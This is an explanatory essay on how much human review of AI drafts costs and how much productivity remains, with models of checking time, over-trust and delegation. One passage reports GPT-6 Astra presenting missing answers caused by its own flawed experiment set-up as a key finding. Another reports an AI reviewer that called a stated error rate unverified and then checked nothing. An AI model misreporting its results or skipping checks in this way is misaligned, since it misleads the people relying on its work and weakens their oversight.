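# Keeping people engaged in AI-assisted work: what careful review costs and what productivity remains

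## What it means to stay engaged, and why it has a price

People who work with AI often start from an AI-generated draft, such as a memo, a medical note or a software change. Somebody then has to decide how much of the draft to read. Reading all of it takes time, which is most of what the AI was supposed to save, but reading too little lets mistakes through to whoever uses the work next.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates the trade-off between speed and accuracy with a thought experiment, using invented numbers. An analyst has to write a short brief on three companies with figures from their official filings, which takes 90 minutes without AI. Two analysts get the same AI draft, in which two figures are wrong. The careful analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes both errors and finishes in 34 minutes. The hasty analyst reads the draft, likes it and sends it on after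 six minutes.

Checking took the careful analyst 28 minutes and resulted in two correct figures. In what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, the hasty analyst saved more time. Lijo prefers a ledger view, which follows the work until someone uses it and counts the trouble its errors cause. The paper's title comes from Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once, saved 44 seconds, and lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

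Whether the 28 minutes were well spent depends on how much time a wrong figure would waste later. Lijo calls the threshold the break-even defect cost, which is the downstream cost of one escaped defect (an error that passes review and reaches whoever uses the work) at which two ways of working come out equal. For this brief it is only 14 minutes per wrong figure, because the draft was bad. If only one draft in ten had contained the two errors, the careful analyst would have spent somewhat under 280 minutes on ten briefs to catch them, or up to 140 minutes per error. As the AI improves, catching each error takes more time.

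### Engagement, review and approval

Engagement means actively working on an AI-assisted task, by framing it, reading the output and testing it, enough to be able to explain and correct the result. Review means any check of AI output before someone uses it, from a glance to a full reconstruction. Both analysts reviewed the brief by that definition, but only the careful one could tell a client which filing a revenue figure came from.

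Formal approval, such as a signature or a click on a button, shows only that a person with the authority to release the work did so. A manager can approve a brief after rebuilding every figure or after reading only the title, and the record looks the same either way. Counting approvals is therefore easy but doesn't measure engagement. Reading is harder to measure, so researchers fall back on traces such as written comments or minutes spent. These also mislead, since a careful reader who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write.

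How much engagement a job involves depends first on the role that the person has in it. Four roles cover most of the range:

- Doing the work with AI help. The person writes, the AI suggests the next line or paragraph, and the person accepts or discards each suggestion as it comes.
- Reviewing every output. The AI writes a full draft and a person checks all of it before it goes further, as the careful analyst did.
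- Reviewing a selection. A person checks some outputs, chosen at random or because they look risky, and lets the rest go.
- Answering only for the result. The person sets the goal and takes responsibility for what comes out, but reads little or none of the work in between.

The same programmer may take on several of these roles in one afternoon, depending partly on the choice of tool. Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, points out that code completion produces short suggestions that a programmer can judge quickly, while a chat tool may return whole classes or test suites that need much closer inspection. The column also suggests that engineers may shift from creating software to validating it, with junior developers making the first pass and senior ones checking how the parts fit together. Seven of its eight sources are blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners, so it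 indicates what practitioners notice but not how common any of it is.

### How software gets from draft to release

Most measurements of AI-assisted work come from software development, where nearly every step leaves a record, so it helps to know the stages code goes through.

A software team keeps one shared copy of its code, and a developer who wants to change it first writes the change on a separate copy. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software over many steps with little human input, can now do this stage alone. The developer or agent then opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that must be approved before joining the shared code. It shows, line by line, what would be added and removed. Automated tests usually run at this point, and they catch the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for.

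A colleague then reviews the changes, asks questions, perhaps sends them back, and eventually approves them. Some approvals come with a page of comments. A silent approval, where a person approves a pull request without writing a comment, is as hard to interpret as the manager's signature on the brief. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared copy that everybody else builds on. The new version may be released to users within minutes or only after weeks, and some merged changes are never released because a developer undoes them first.

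Because these stages run in sequence, a gain at one may not reach the finished output. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and two to review, and the team's reviewers are already busy all day. Cutting the writing time to one hour will lengthen the review queue without releasing any more changes. Pass-through, the share of a gain at one stage that appears in finished output, is zero here unless the reviewers start reading faster or reading less. Gəruslu quotes one practitioner who says that "the bottleneck has shifted from writing code to reviewing AI-generated code".

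Reading is only part of the work. Gəruslu defines the oversight burden as the whole effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what the AI made. A reviewer who finds a subtle fault in a long change may spend far more time repairing it than finding it.

### Four things that people call productivity

Claims about AI and productivity conflict partly because they refer to different quantities. At least four are in common use, and the example of the two analysts can illustrate the differences.

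Time saved is the share of the unaided time that a worker no longer spends with AI. The careful analyst saves 62% of the ninety minutes and the hasty one saves 93%. The same comparison can be expressed as a speed-up, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, including checking and repair. The speed-up is about 2.6 for the careful analyst and 15 for the hasty one.

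The amount produced is the number of drafts, lines of code or pull requests. In a six-hour day, an analyst working by hand writes four briefs, the careful analyst writes ten, and the hasty analyst writes sixty.

Finished output includes only work that is ready to use. Lijo defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a fabricated citation, and a finished brief has none. If every draft had two wrong figures, none of the hasty analyst's sixty briefs would be finished. In software, the nearest equivalent to a finished brief is a released change that works.

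Value is what the finished work is worth to somebody. If the client wanted only four briefs, the careful analyst's other six are worth nothing, however sound they are. Value also depends on the stakes, and Lijo declines to give errors a standard weight because no single weight fits both a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide.

Which measure matters depends on how much work is waiting. For a firm that needs one brief a day, time matters most, and careful checking takes 28 minutes. For a firm with hundreds of briefs in the queue, daily output matters most, and the same checking cuts it from sixty briefs to ten. The second firm probably faces more pressure to skip review and would let more errors through if it did.

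### Why organisations want somebody to have read it

The plainest reason is that drafts contain errors and a reader can catch some of them.

Accountability is another. When a brief misleads a client, the client wants a person who can explain what happened and put it right. Gəruslu expects people to remain responsible for the integrity of software systems even as models get better at design, especially where safety is at stake. This forecast about institutions is reasonable, since courts and customers are used to dealing with people.

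People also need to understand the software. It stays in use for years, and those who maintain it have to know why it works the way it does before they can safely change it. Code can run without errors and still fit badly with the million lines around it. People who stop doing the work may also lose the skill to judge it.

These reasons do not all call for the same amount of reading. A company could leave error-catching to tests or to review by another AI system, provided that they catch as much as a person would. Accountability doesn't strictly require reading either, since newspaper editors answer for pages they never saw. But an editor can ask the reporter, while somebody who answers for an AI's work without having read it may find that no person knows the answer. Understanding is the hardest to delegate, because a check by another system doesn't make a program any clearer to the engineer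 who must repair it. An organisation that cares only about errors therefore has more ways to reduce how much people read than one that needs its people to know what they have built.

### How matters stand in late 2026

At some companies, AI already writes most of the code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026 and disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item on the amended filing, reports that the code each engineer contributed per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

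The headline of *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), from the Brazilian site TecStudio, describes the 45-fold figure as productivity 45 times higher. The figure is for the amount of code produced per engineer. It may accompany a large rise in finished output or value, but it doesn't measure either.

Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code. Reading forty-five times as much code with the same care would take more than 22 hours a day. Either reading has become much faster, or machines do much of it, or people now read a smaller share of what they approve. Some of the work may no longer go through a reviewer at all. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026).

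Staying engaged matters for quality when AI drafts aren't good enough to use as they stand. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them, including the top two on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

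Epoch had run the exercise in October with slightly older models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research planning. They had about the context that a new hire would get, one attempt at each task and no human help. The best two models met 65% of the items Epoch would judge an employee on. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, insist that this is still a failed task, because a person has to evaluate the output and fix each mistake.

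In one of those mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Comparing the report with the data would not have exposed the error, because the 22% was correct. The reviewer had to know how the experiment worked and wonder whether the set-up had caused the result. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) similarly observes that the newest models' weak spots are no longer simple errors or hallucinations and have become harder to describe. The careful analyst's method of checking figures against filings will catch fewer of the faults that remain.

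Epoch's result is a limited guide to ordinary office work. The models worked alone, so the test gives little evidence of how fast a person would be with their help, and none of how long the repairs would take. The selection also favours tasks that the models fail. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. For jobs like that one, carefully reviewing every output may already be a waste of time.

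For the rest, somebody still has to read, and the time that takes reduces the time the AI saves. In Lijo's example, the AI could have saved at most 84 minutes. The careful analyst saved 56, giving up a third of the possible gain to get the figures right. In real tasks, checking can take longer than the drafting it replaced, and a person can check and still miss the error. How much of the possible gain does careful review use up in practice, and does any remain?

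## How checking time limits the gain on a single task

Suppose a report takes 120 minutes to write without AI. With AI, the writer spends 6 minutes giving instructions and waiting for a draft, then 24 minutes checking it.

A writer who sends the draft on unchecked finishes in six minutes, a speed-up of 20 times. Checking the draft brings the total to 30 minutes and cuts the speed-up to four times, even if the writer finds nothing wrong. Since there are no mistakes to fix in that case, the drop comes entirely from the 24 minutes spent checking.

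### The speed-up ceiling

Call the unaided time H, and let P, L and V stand for the minutes spent specifying the task, waiting for the draft and checking it. The assisted task takes at least P + L + V minutes, because repairs can only add to that. The speed-up therefore can't exceed

H / (P + L + V),

which is the speed-up ceiling. Lijo points out that this is a version of Amdahl's law, a result from 1967 about computers. When only part of a job gets faster, the part that doesn't limits the speed of the whole.

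For the report, the ceiling is 120/30, or four times. An AI that cut the six minutes of instructions and waiting to one would raise it only to 4.8, while halving the checking time would raise it to 6.7. Benchmarks that score AI models on accuracy don't measure P, L or V, so they give no information about the ceiling.

In practice, some drafts also fail the check. If the writer accepts 70% of drafts and rewrites the other 30% by hand, the average report takes 6 + 24 + 0.3 × 120 = 66 minutes, and the speed-up falls to about 1.8. Using every draft unchecked would save 114 minutes per report, but checking takes 24 of those minutes and rewriting takes an average of 36, which leaves a saving of 54 minutes.

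The same formula shows when AI stops saving time. With these times, a writer who accepts fewer than one draft in four would be faster without the AI, because checking and rewriting would take more than 120 minutes on average. That threshold is always one divided by the ceiling, so when a task has a low ceiling, the AI must be very reliable to save any time.

### What OpenAI's figures imply

OpenAI applied this kind of arithmetic to professional work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by AI and by a professional.

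The time analysis imagines an expert who asks the AI for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − acceptance rate) × H.

On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, which GPT-5 produced in about four and a half minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues set the acceptance rate at the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the AI's work, which was 39% for GPT-5. If the expert does the other 61% of tasks from scratch after reviewing the draft, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of about 44 minutes.

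They also considered an expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one is acceptable.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speed-up, AI time only | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Claims of hundredfold speed-ups come from the AI-only column. GPT-4o has the best figure in that column because it produced drafts fastest, but the worst in the next two because experts rejected most of those drafts. Drafting and review take about 110 minutes on a 404-minute task, so experts must accept roughly 27% of drafts for the AI to break even. GPT-4o falls well short of that rate, and o4-mini barely exceeds it.

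Some of the assumptions behind the 1.12 and 1.39 make AI look worse than it was. A draft that loses to an experienced professional's work may still be usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they called about 29% bad or catastrophic. If an expert redid only those, about 18% of all drafts would need redoing and the speed-up would be roughly 2.2. The review time comes from graders who were comparing pieces of work and justifying their choice, which may take longer than an ordinary check. The comparison also leaves out the time someone would have spent reviewing the professional's own work.

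Other assumptions favor the AI. The formula leaves out P because each task came with a complete written brief. If writing such a brief took half an hour, GPT-5's ceiling would fall from about 3.6 to 2.8. Shorter briefs would take less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length. The formula also assumes that review is perfect and doesn't count the damage from the worst mistakes, although raters judged about 3% of the losing drafts catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

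Lijo gives a range because the time needed to repair a failed draft is uncertain. If a repair takes anywhere from no time to as long as a full rewrite, GPT-5's speed-up on one try is between 1.12 and 3.56 times. The upper figure, 404/113.5, is the ceiling and does not depend on how good the drafts are.

GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* now presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's frontier model. Experts would probably accept more drafts from a newer model. If the times stayed the same, the speed-up would be about 2.1 at 80% acceptance and 3.0 at 95%. Even at 100%, it would be only about 3.6 unless reviewing became faster. On harder work, the acceptance rate may not have risen much. None of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task, and an expert who discarded every draft would take longer than one who worked without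 AI. On such tasks, the AI can save time only if the expert repairs its drafts instead of redoing the work.

### When checking pays for itself

The ceiling reflects the time that checking takes, but the benefit of checking depends on what the errors would lead to if nobody caught them. In the report example, checking and rewriting raise the average time per report from six minutes to 66. If the check finds every defect, those extra 60 minutes prevent an average of 0.3 escaped defects per report. Checking therefore saves time overall if a bad report would later waste more than 200 minutes (60/0.3).

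The break-even cost has two parts. Finding a defect takes an average of 24/0.3 = 80 minutes of checking, and rewriting the report takes another 120. Only the 80 minutes depends on how good the AI is. If the AI improved until 3% of drafts were defective, finding a defect would take 800 minutes of checking and the break-even cost would rise to 920 minutes. Checking would then be harder to justify, even though the speed-up with checking would rise from 1.8 to about 3.6.

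Compared with writing by hand, sending on every AI draft unchecked saves 114 minutes a report and lets through 0.3 defects. If handwritten reports have no errors, the two options break even when a bad report loses 380 minutes. When the loss is between 200 and 380 minutes, unchecked AI still beats writing by hand, but checked AI is better than both. A manager who compared only the first two would be satisfied with unchecked AI and miss the better option.

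Lijo calculates a break-even point from an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because the AI of the time handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. Using GPT-4 saved 6.8 minutes but led to 13.9 more wrong answers per hundred, so it was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes. That is not much longer than solving the problem without AI, and a client who has acted on bad advice will usually lose more than that.

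### How long to keep looking

Treating review as a 24-minute check that finds every error is a simplification, because people can stop early and longer checks find more. Lijo models how long a sensible person would spend checking.

It borrows its account of searching from work done for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

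where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. With κ at five minutes, a reader finds 63% of defects in the first five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. Each further minute finds less than the one before.

Let q be the share of drafts with a defect, R the minutes needed to repair one, and c the minutes an escaped defect wastes downstream. One more minute of checking costs a minute. In return it gives a small chance of catching a defect, which saves c − R minutes. As the search goes on and finds nothing, that chance shrinks, and the reader should stop when the expected saving per minute falls to one. With a little algebra, that happens when the probability that the draft still hides an undiscovered defect has dropped to

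κ / (c − R).

The AI's error rate q does not appear in this expression, so a worse draft has the same stopping point, but a reader has to search longer to reach it.

In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600 (a defect that takes ten hours to unwind), so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The best checking time is κ × ln(q/0.85%), where ln is the natural logarithm, and it is zero when q is already below the threshold. The results for several error rates are:

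| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

As the share of bad drafts from the AI falls from 30% to 1%, checking time drops from 18 minutes to less than one, but the same number of defects reach the client. The reviewer gets the whole improvement as saved time. Quality starts to rise only after the AI is good enough that nobody should be checking its drafts.

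Because checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, every tenfold drop in that rate removes the same amount of checking, about 11.5 minutes here, as long as checking is still worthwhile. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy barely changes a leaderboard score, but where mistakes are serious enough, it saves a reviewer as much time as going from 90% to 99%.

To reduce the number of defects that escape while people still check the work, an organisation has to change something other than the AI's accuracy. The most useful candidate is κ, the time it takes to find a defect. If sources, tests or a clear list of changes halved κ, the threshold would fall to about 0.42% and half as many defects would escape. At a 10% error rate, the best checking time would also fall, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At a 1% error rate, it would rise from under one minute to about two, because checking that was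 barely worthwhile before would now be clearly worthwhile.

### The cost of trusting too much, and of learning when to trust

In the model, the reader decides how long to check a draft based on what she believes the error rate is. Suppose she believes it is a tenth of the true rate, but still high enough to justify some checking. With Lijo's numbers, she spends about 12 minutes less per draft, and the rate of escaped defects rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. The extra defects add about 46 minutes per draft downstream, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes, but someone timing her work would see only the 12 minutes saved.

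Underestimating the AI does much less harm than overestimating it. A reader who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is spends about seven minutes per draft on unnecessary checking. Someone who isn't sure how good the AI is should therefore err towards suspicion, though there is plenty of evidence that people drift towards trust.

The reader can estimate the error rate by auditing drafts thoroughly and counting the defects. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below 0.85%, she needs 352 defect-free drafts in a row. The number needed is roughly three divided by the threshold. In the report example, a full check takes 24 minutes and a rewrite takes 120. If an escaped defect wastes 600 minutes, checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below 5%. Establishing with the same confidence that the rate is that low takes 59 clean audits in a row, or almost 24 hours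 of checking.

An AI can be good enough to leave unchecked and still fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5% is below the 0.85% threshold, but it would produce at least one defect in 352 drafts about five times out of six. The audits must also cover the same kind of task, and a new version of the AI arguably restarts the count. Organisations that replace their model every few months may therefore never finish an audit for high-stakes work, though they could finish one for low-stakes work in a week.

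### Which results depend on the assumptions

The model assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that the chance of finding it follows the exponential curve, and that repaired drafts are sound. It also assumes that the reader minimises total expected minutes, including those other people lose because of the defect, and that she decides in advance how long to check and doesn't stop early if she finds the defect.

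The ceiling depends on almost none of this, only on the fact that repairs take time. The finding that over-trust makes work faster and worse also holds for any search curve. Lijo tried two other curves, and in 12 comparisons over-trust never made work slower or reduced errors.

The table above depends more on the choice of curve. Under the other curves, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped defects changes as the AI improves. If readers stop at the first defect they find, for example, that share is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are defective and 0.84% when 2% are, so a better AI leaves slightly more defects in the finished work.

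The assumption of a single defect seems least realistic for long documents or large software changes, where errors come in batches and repairs can introduce new ones. The 0.85% figure is too precise to use as a target for a real office. The general lesson is that people will use better AI to save time before they use it to improve quality, which assumes only that they weigh the time spent checking against the risk of missing an error.

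### A test on AI reviewers

In October 2026, Lijo tested parts of the model with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer and no human participants. It checked short briefs, each with nine figures drawn from company filings. Some drafts contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up any figure in the filings, and its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes by this count, so it saved time on average whenever more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

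When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model implies. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, switching from nothing to everything between error rates of 2% and 5%. From 10% upwards it always checked every figure, and no errors escaped. These results don't test the flat 0.85%, because nine lookups completed the search, while the model assumes a search that is never quite complete.

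Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts had errors when 30% did, and the reviewer clearly over-trusted them. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. By the time values in the instructions, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes downstream. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. Adding an instruction to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

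The experiment also tested a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. Adding a reviewer to it corrected nothing, but cost more than twice as much and took over three times as long as having the stronger model write the brief alone.

These results are relevant to the many companies that now use one AI to check another, but they are weak evidence about people. A model can follow the arithmetic in its instructions, whereas a tired analyst has no such instructions and may not know the error rate. The study also used only one reviewer model and one kind of task, and most of the errors were planted.

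### When the person checking doesn't pay for the mistake

Lijo's reader cares about every minute a defect will waste, whoever loses it, but employees often don't. Suppose an escaped defect wastes 600 minutes, but only 60 of them fall on the person who let it through. Her personal threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. If the AI gets one draft in ten wrong, she will sensibly check nothing, and more than ten times as many defects will escape as the organisation would like. She isn't over-trusting the AI, since she may know its error rate exactly.

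Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Their worker simultaneously chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check, weighing her effort against her stake in success. The employer has a larger stake in success and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

The worker's best choice is one of three: do the task by hand, delegate it and check, or delegate it without checking. Mixing them doesn't help because her gain is proportional to the share of work she delegates, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. A small change in the AI or in her skill can therefore move her from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it unchecked. In an extension that adds a rising penalty for heavy delegation, the switch becomes gradual, but the three patterns remain.

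In the paper's illustrative example, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer, who also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. If the worker can't spot AI errors at all and her effort cost is 3 units, she delegates, because that saves her 3 units and loses her only 1.4 through extra failures. The employer is worse off, gaining 0.9 from her reduced effort but losing 2.6 through the failures.

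Now suppose the AI improves to 70%. A quicker colleague, for whom the task takes only one unit of effort, used to do it by hand because delegating would have lost her 1.4. With the better AI, delegating loses her only 0.7, so she switches. Her success rate falls from 75% to 70%, which leaves the employer one unit worse off than before the AI improved. This loss occurs when the AI is good enough that people delegate to it but not yet as good as they are, so it would disappear if the AI improved past 75%.

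Better checking skills can have the same perverse effect over a narrow range, by leading a worker to delegate before she is skilled enough to do so safely. Beyond that range they help, and in this model they matter more than speed at doing the work by hand. Huang and colleagues also find that rewarding checking directly, where an employer can observe it, narrows the conditions under which quality falls.

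To show how the model could use real data, they fitted it to one radiologist who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. With AI, the radiologist took about a third less time and matched the experts on every finding in 39.5% of cases, compared with 44.7% without it. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. The fitted model implies that the radiologist caught only about 9% of the AI's errors and would have done better working alone. But the difference between 39.5% and 44.7% is two cases, and the exercise shows only that the model can be fitted to real data, without testing whether people behave this way.

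### What happens when the task gets bigger

All the examples so far involve a task of fixed size. AI now takes on work that would have taken a person days, and it matters whether human effort grows with the size of the task.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues that checking time limits the gain on a single task. The model treats a task as a series of decisions. Some fraction of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't guess what the person wants, so the person has to spell it out. The person must also check the output, correct errors and divide up the work. Each of these takes effort in proportion to the number of decisions, so a task twice as large takes twice the human effort. A better AI lowers the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

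In simulations with 30% novel decisions, a more capable AI cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total effort still doubled when the task doubled in length. If the report task were twice as long, it would take 240 minutes by hand and 60 with a perfect AI, so the maximum speedup would still be fourfold.

The simulations can't confirm this, because they build in the model's assumptions. Liang calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping" and says it could fail if one instruction settles many smaller decisions, or if automated tests make the effort of checking nearly independent of length. It could also fail if the AI learns the person's preferences during the task and so needs fewer instructions as it goes along, which Liang considers the most likely way. A stronger form of the claim is that human effort falls from proportional to almost nothing with no stage in between.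 Liang says this prediction is the most likely to be wrong.

The reason to check long tasks along the way is that errors accumulate. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it almost never does. For each stretch of work between checks to have at least an 80% chance of being error-free, a person would have to check every 22 steps at 99% accuracy and every four steps at 95%.

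Demirer, Horton and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) by changing one assumption. In their model, an AI can pass its output straight from one step to the next, and a person checks only the final result. A data scientist might let the AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft the report, and read only the report. If the result fails the check, the AI reruns the whole chain. The expected human time is the time needed to manage one attempt, divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

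If the two-hour report is split into four 30-minute steps, the 30 minutes of instructing, waiting and checking becomes four lots of 7.5 minutes. With a perfect AI, checking each step gives a maximum speed-up of four, as before. Checking only at the end takes 7.5 minutes and raises the maximum to 16.

| AI success rate per step | Speed-up, check after each step | Speed-up, one check at the end |
|---|---|---|
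| 100% | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 10.5 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Chaining is slower when the success rate per step is below about 63%, because a failure at any step means starting over. Above that rate, chaining's advantage grows quickly, so the gains from better AI are uneven. In one example from Demirer and colleagues, the cost of a two-step process falls slowly from 18 to 12.5 as the AI improves over a wide range. Chaining then becomes worthwhile, and a smaller further improvement reduces the cost from 12.5 to 2.

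The order of the steps also affects how much time the AI saves. Suppose a task has ten steps that each take five minutes by hand, and the AI does five of them perfectly but nearly always fails at the others. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest way to divide the work takes 30 minutes, because a person has to check each easy step separately. If the five easy steps come together, it takes 26 minutes, because one check covers them all. A firm may give the AI a step that a person does better, because doing it by hand would split a run of AI steps and add another check.

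Some evidence suggests that work follows this pattern. In data on Claude use, Demirer and colleagues found that the steps people give to AI tend to come one after another, and that people use AI for fewer of the suitable steps in occupations where those steps are scattered. The data are rough because a language model supplied the order of steps in each occupation, and they don't cover how well people checked the results.

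The weak point of the optimistic case is the model's assumption that one check of the final product takes the same time however many steps came before it, and reveals a failure in any of them. This may be close to true for a program with thorough tests, but it is false for mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's in Epoch's pilot experiment, which checking the final report against its data would not have exposed. When the final product doesn't reveal such errors, a reviewer has to go back through the earlier steps, so checking time again grows with the number of steps and most of the sixteenfold speed-up disappears.

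## Why people stop checking an AI that is usually right

The reader in Lijo's model checks each draft for as long as the risk of an error justifies. Real reviewers often check less, usually without anyone deciding that they should.

Suppose a reviewer handles 15 AI-drafted reports a day and spends 24 minutes carefully checking each one, or six hours in total. At first, one draft in five contains an error, so she finds about three a day and is regularly reminded why she checks. Then her company switches to a better AI that gets only one draft in 300 wrong. She now finds about one error a month, or one for every 120 hours of checking.

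One busy afternoon she skims four of the reports. They are almost certainly fine, so nothing happens. If one had been wrong, she might never have heard about it, because someone else would have found the mistake weeks later. Skimming a bad report feels the same to her as skimming a good one, while a full check takes 24 minutes every time, so she skims more the next week. Her manager notices only that reports are going out faster, and a new colleague who learns the job by watching her never sees a full check.

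Rare errors are also harder to spot, even for someone who is still checking. Psychologists have found that in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Lijo's model doesn't include this effect. If rarity doubled the average time needed to find a defect from five minutes to ten, the share of drafts that go out with an error would rise from 0.85% to about 1.7%, as long as the AI's own error rate was above 1.7%. A more accurate AI could therefore lead to more errors in the finished work.

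The reviewer's incentives push in the same direction, because a client or colleague bears most of the cost of what she misses.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people are less attentive when an AI is more accurate. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and gave each 44 applications for a software job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's mathematics, so each decision could be scored as right or wrong.

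Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One worked without AI, and the others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters read in the instructions how accurate their AI was, and practised with feedback before the 32 decisions that counted. They earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds, and those with the 85% AI about 19. The difference between the two AI groups is statistically clear. Both groups clicked on about the same number of sections, so the 75% group apparently spent the extra time looking longer rather than opening more of each application.

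The effect on decisions is much less certain. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point difference between the AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The only evidence favoring the weaker AI came from a ten-point score that also counted how confident recruiters were, and it was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Most of the weaker AI's advantage came from more experienced recruiters.

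The estimates suggest that recruiters with the high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, but some popular accounts say they made worse ones. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes one such account from Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time and effort. He also notes that the instructions said one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded more to this wording than to the ten-point difference in accuracy.

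The experiment is therefore good evidence that people spend less time on work from an AI they believe is better, but weak evidence that spending less time makes their decisions worse.

### When people do check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that paying less attention is a choice that changes with the circumstances, rather than a fixed human weakness. They ran five studies with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to what people in pilot studies managed alone. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

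When the AI gave no explanation, people over-relied on it more in medium mazes than in easy ones, because checking its answer meant solving a harder maze. Showing some participants the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the hardest, where tracing the route was much less work than searching a 50-by-50 grid.

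The explanation had to be easy to check to reduce over-reliance. When the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people over-relied on it more than when it highlighted the route, and no less than when it gave no explanation. In another version, the highlighting turned blue after the point where the route went through a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

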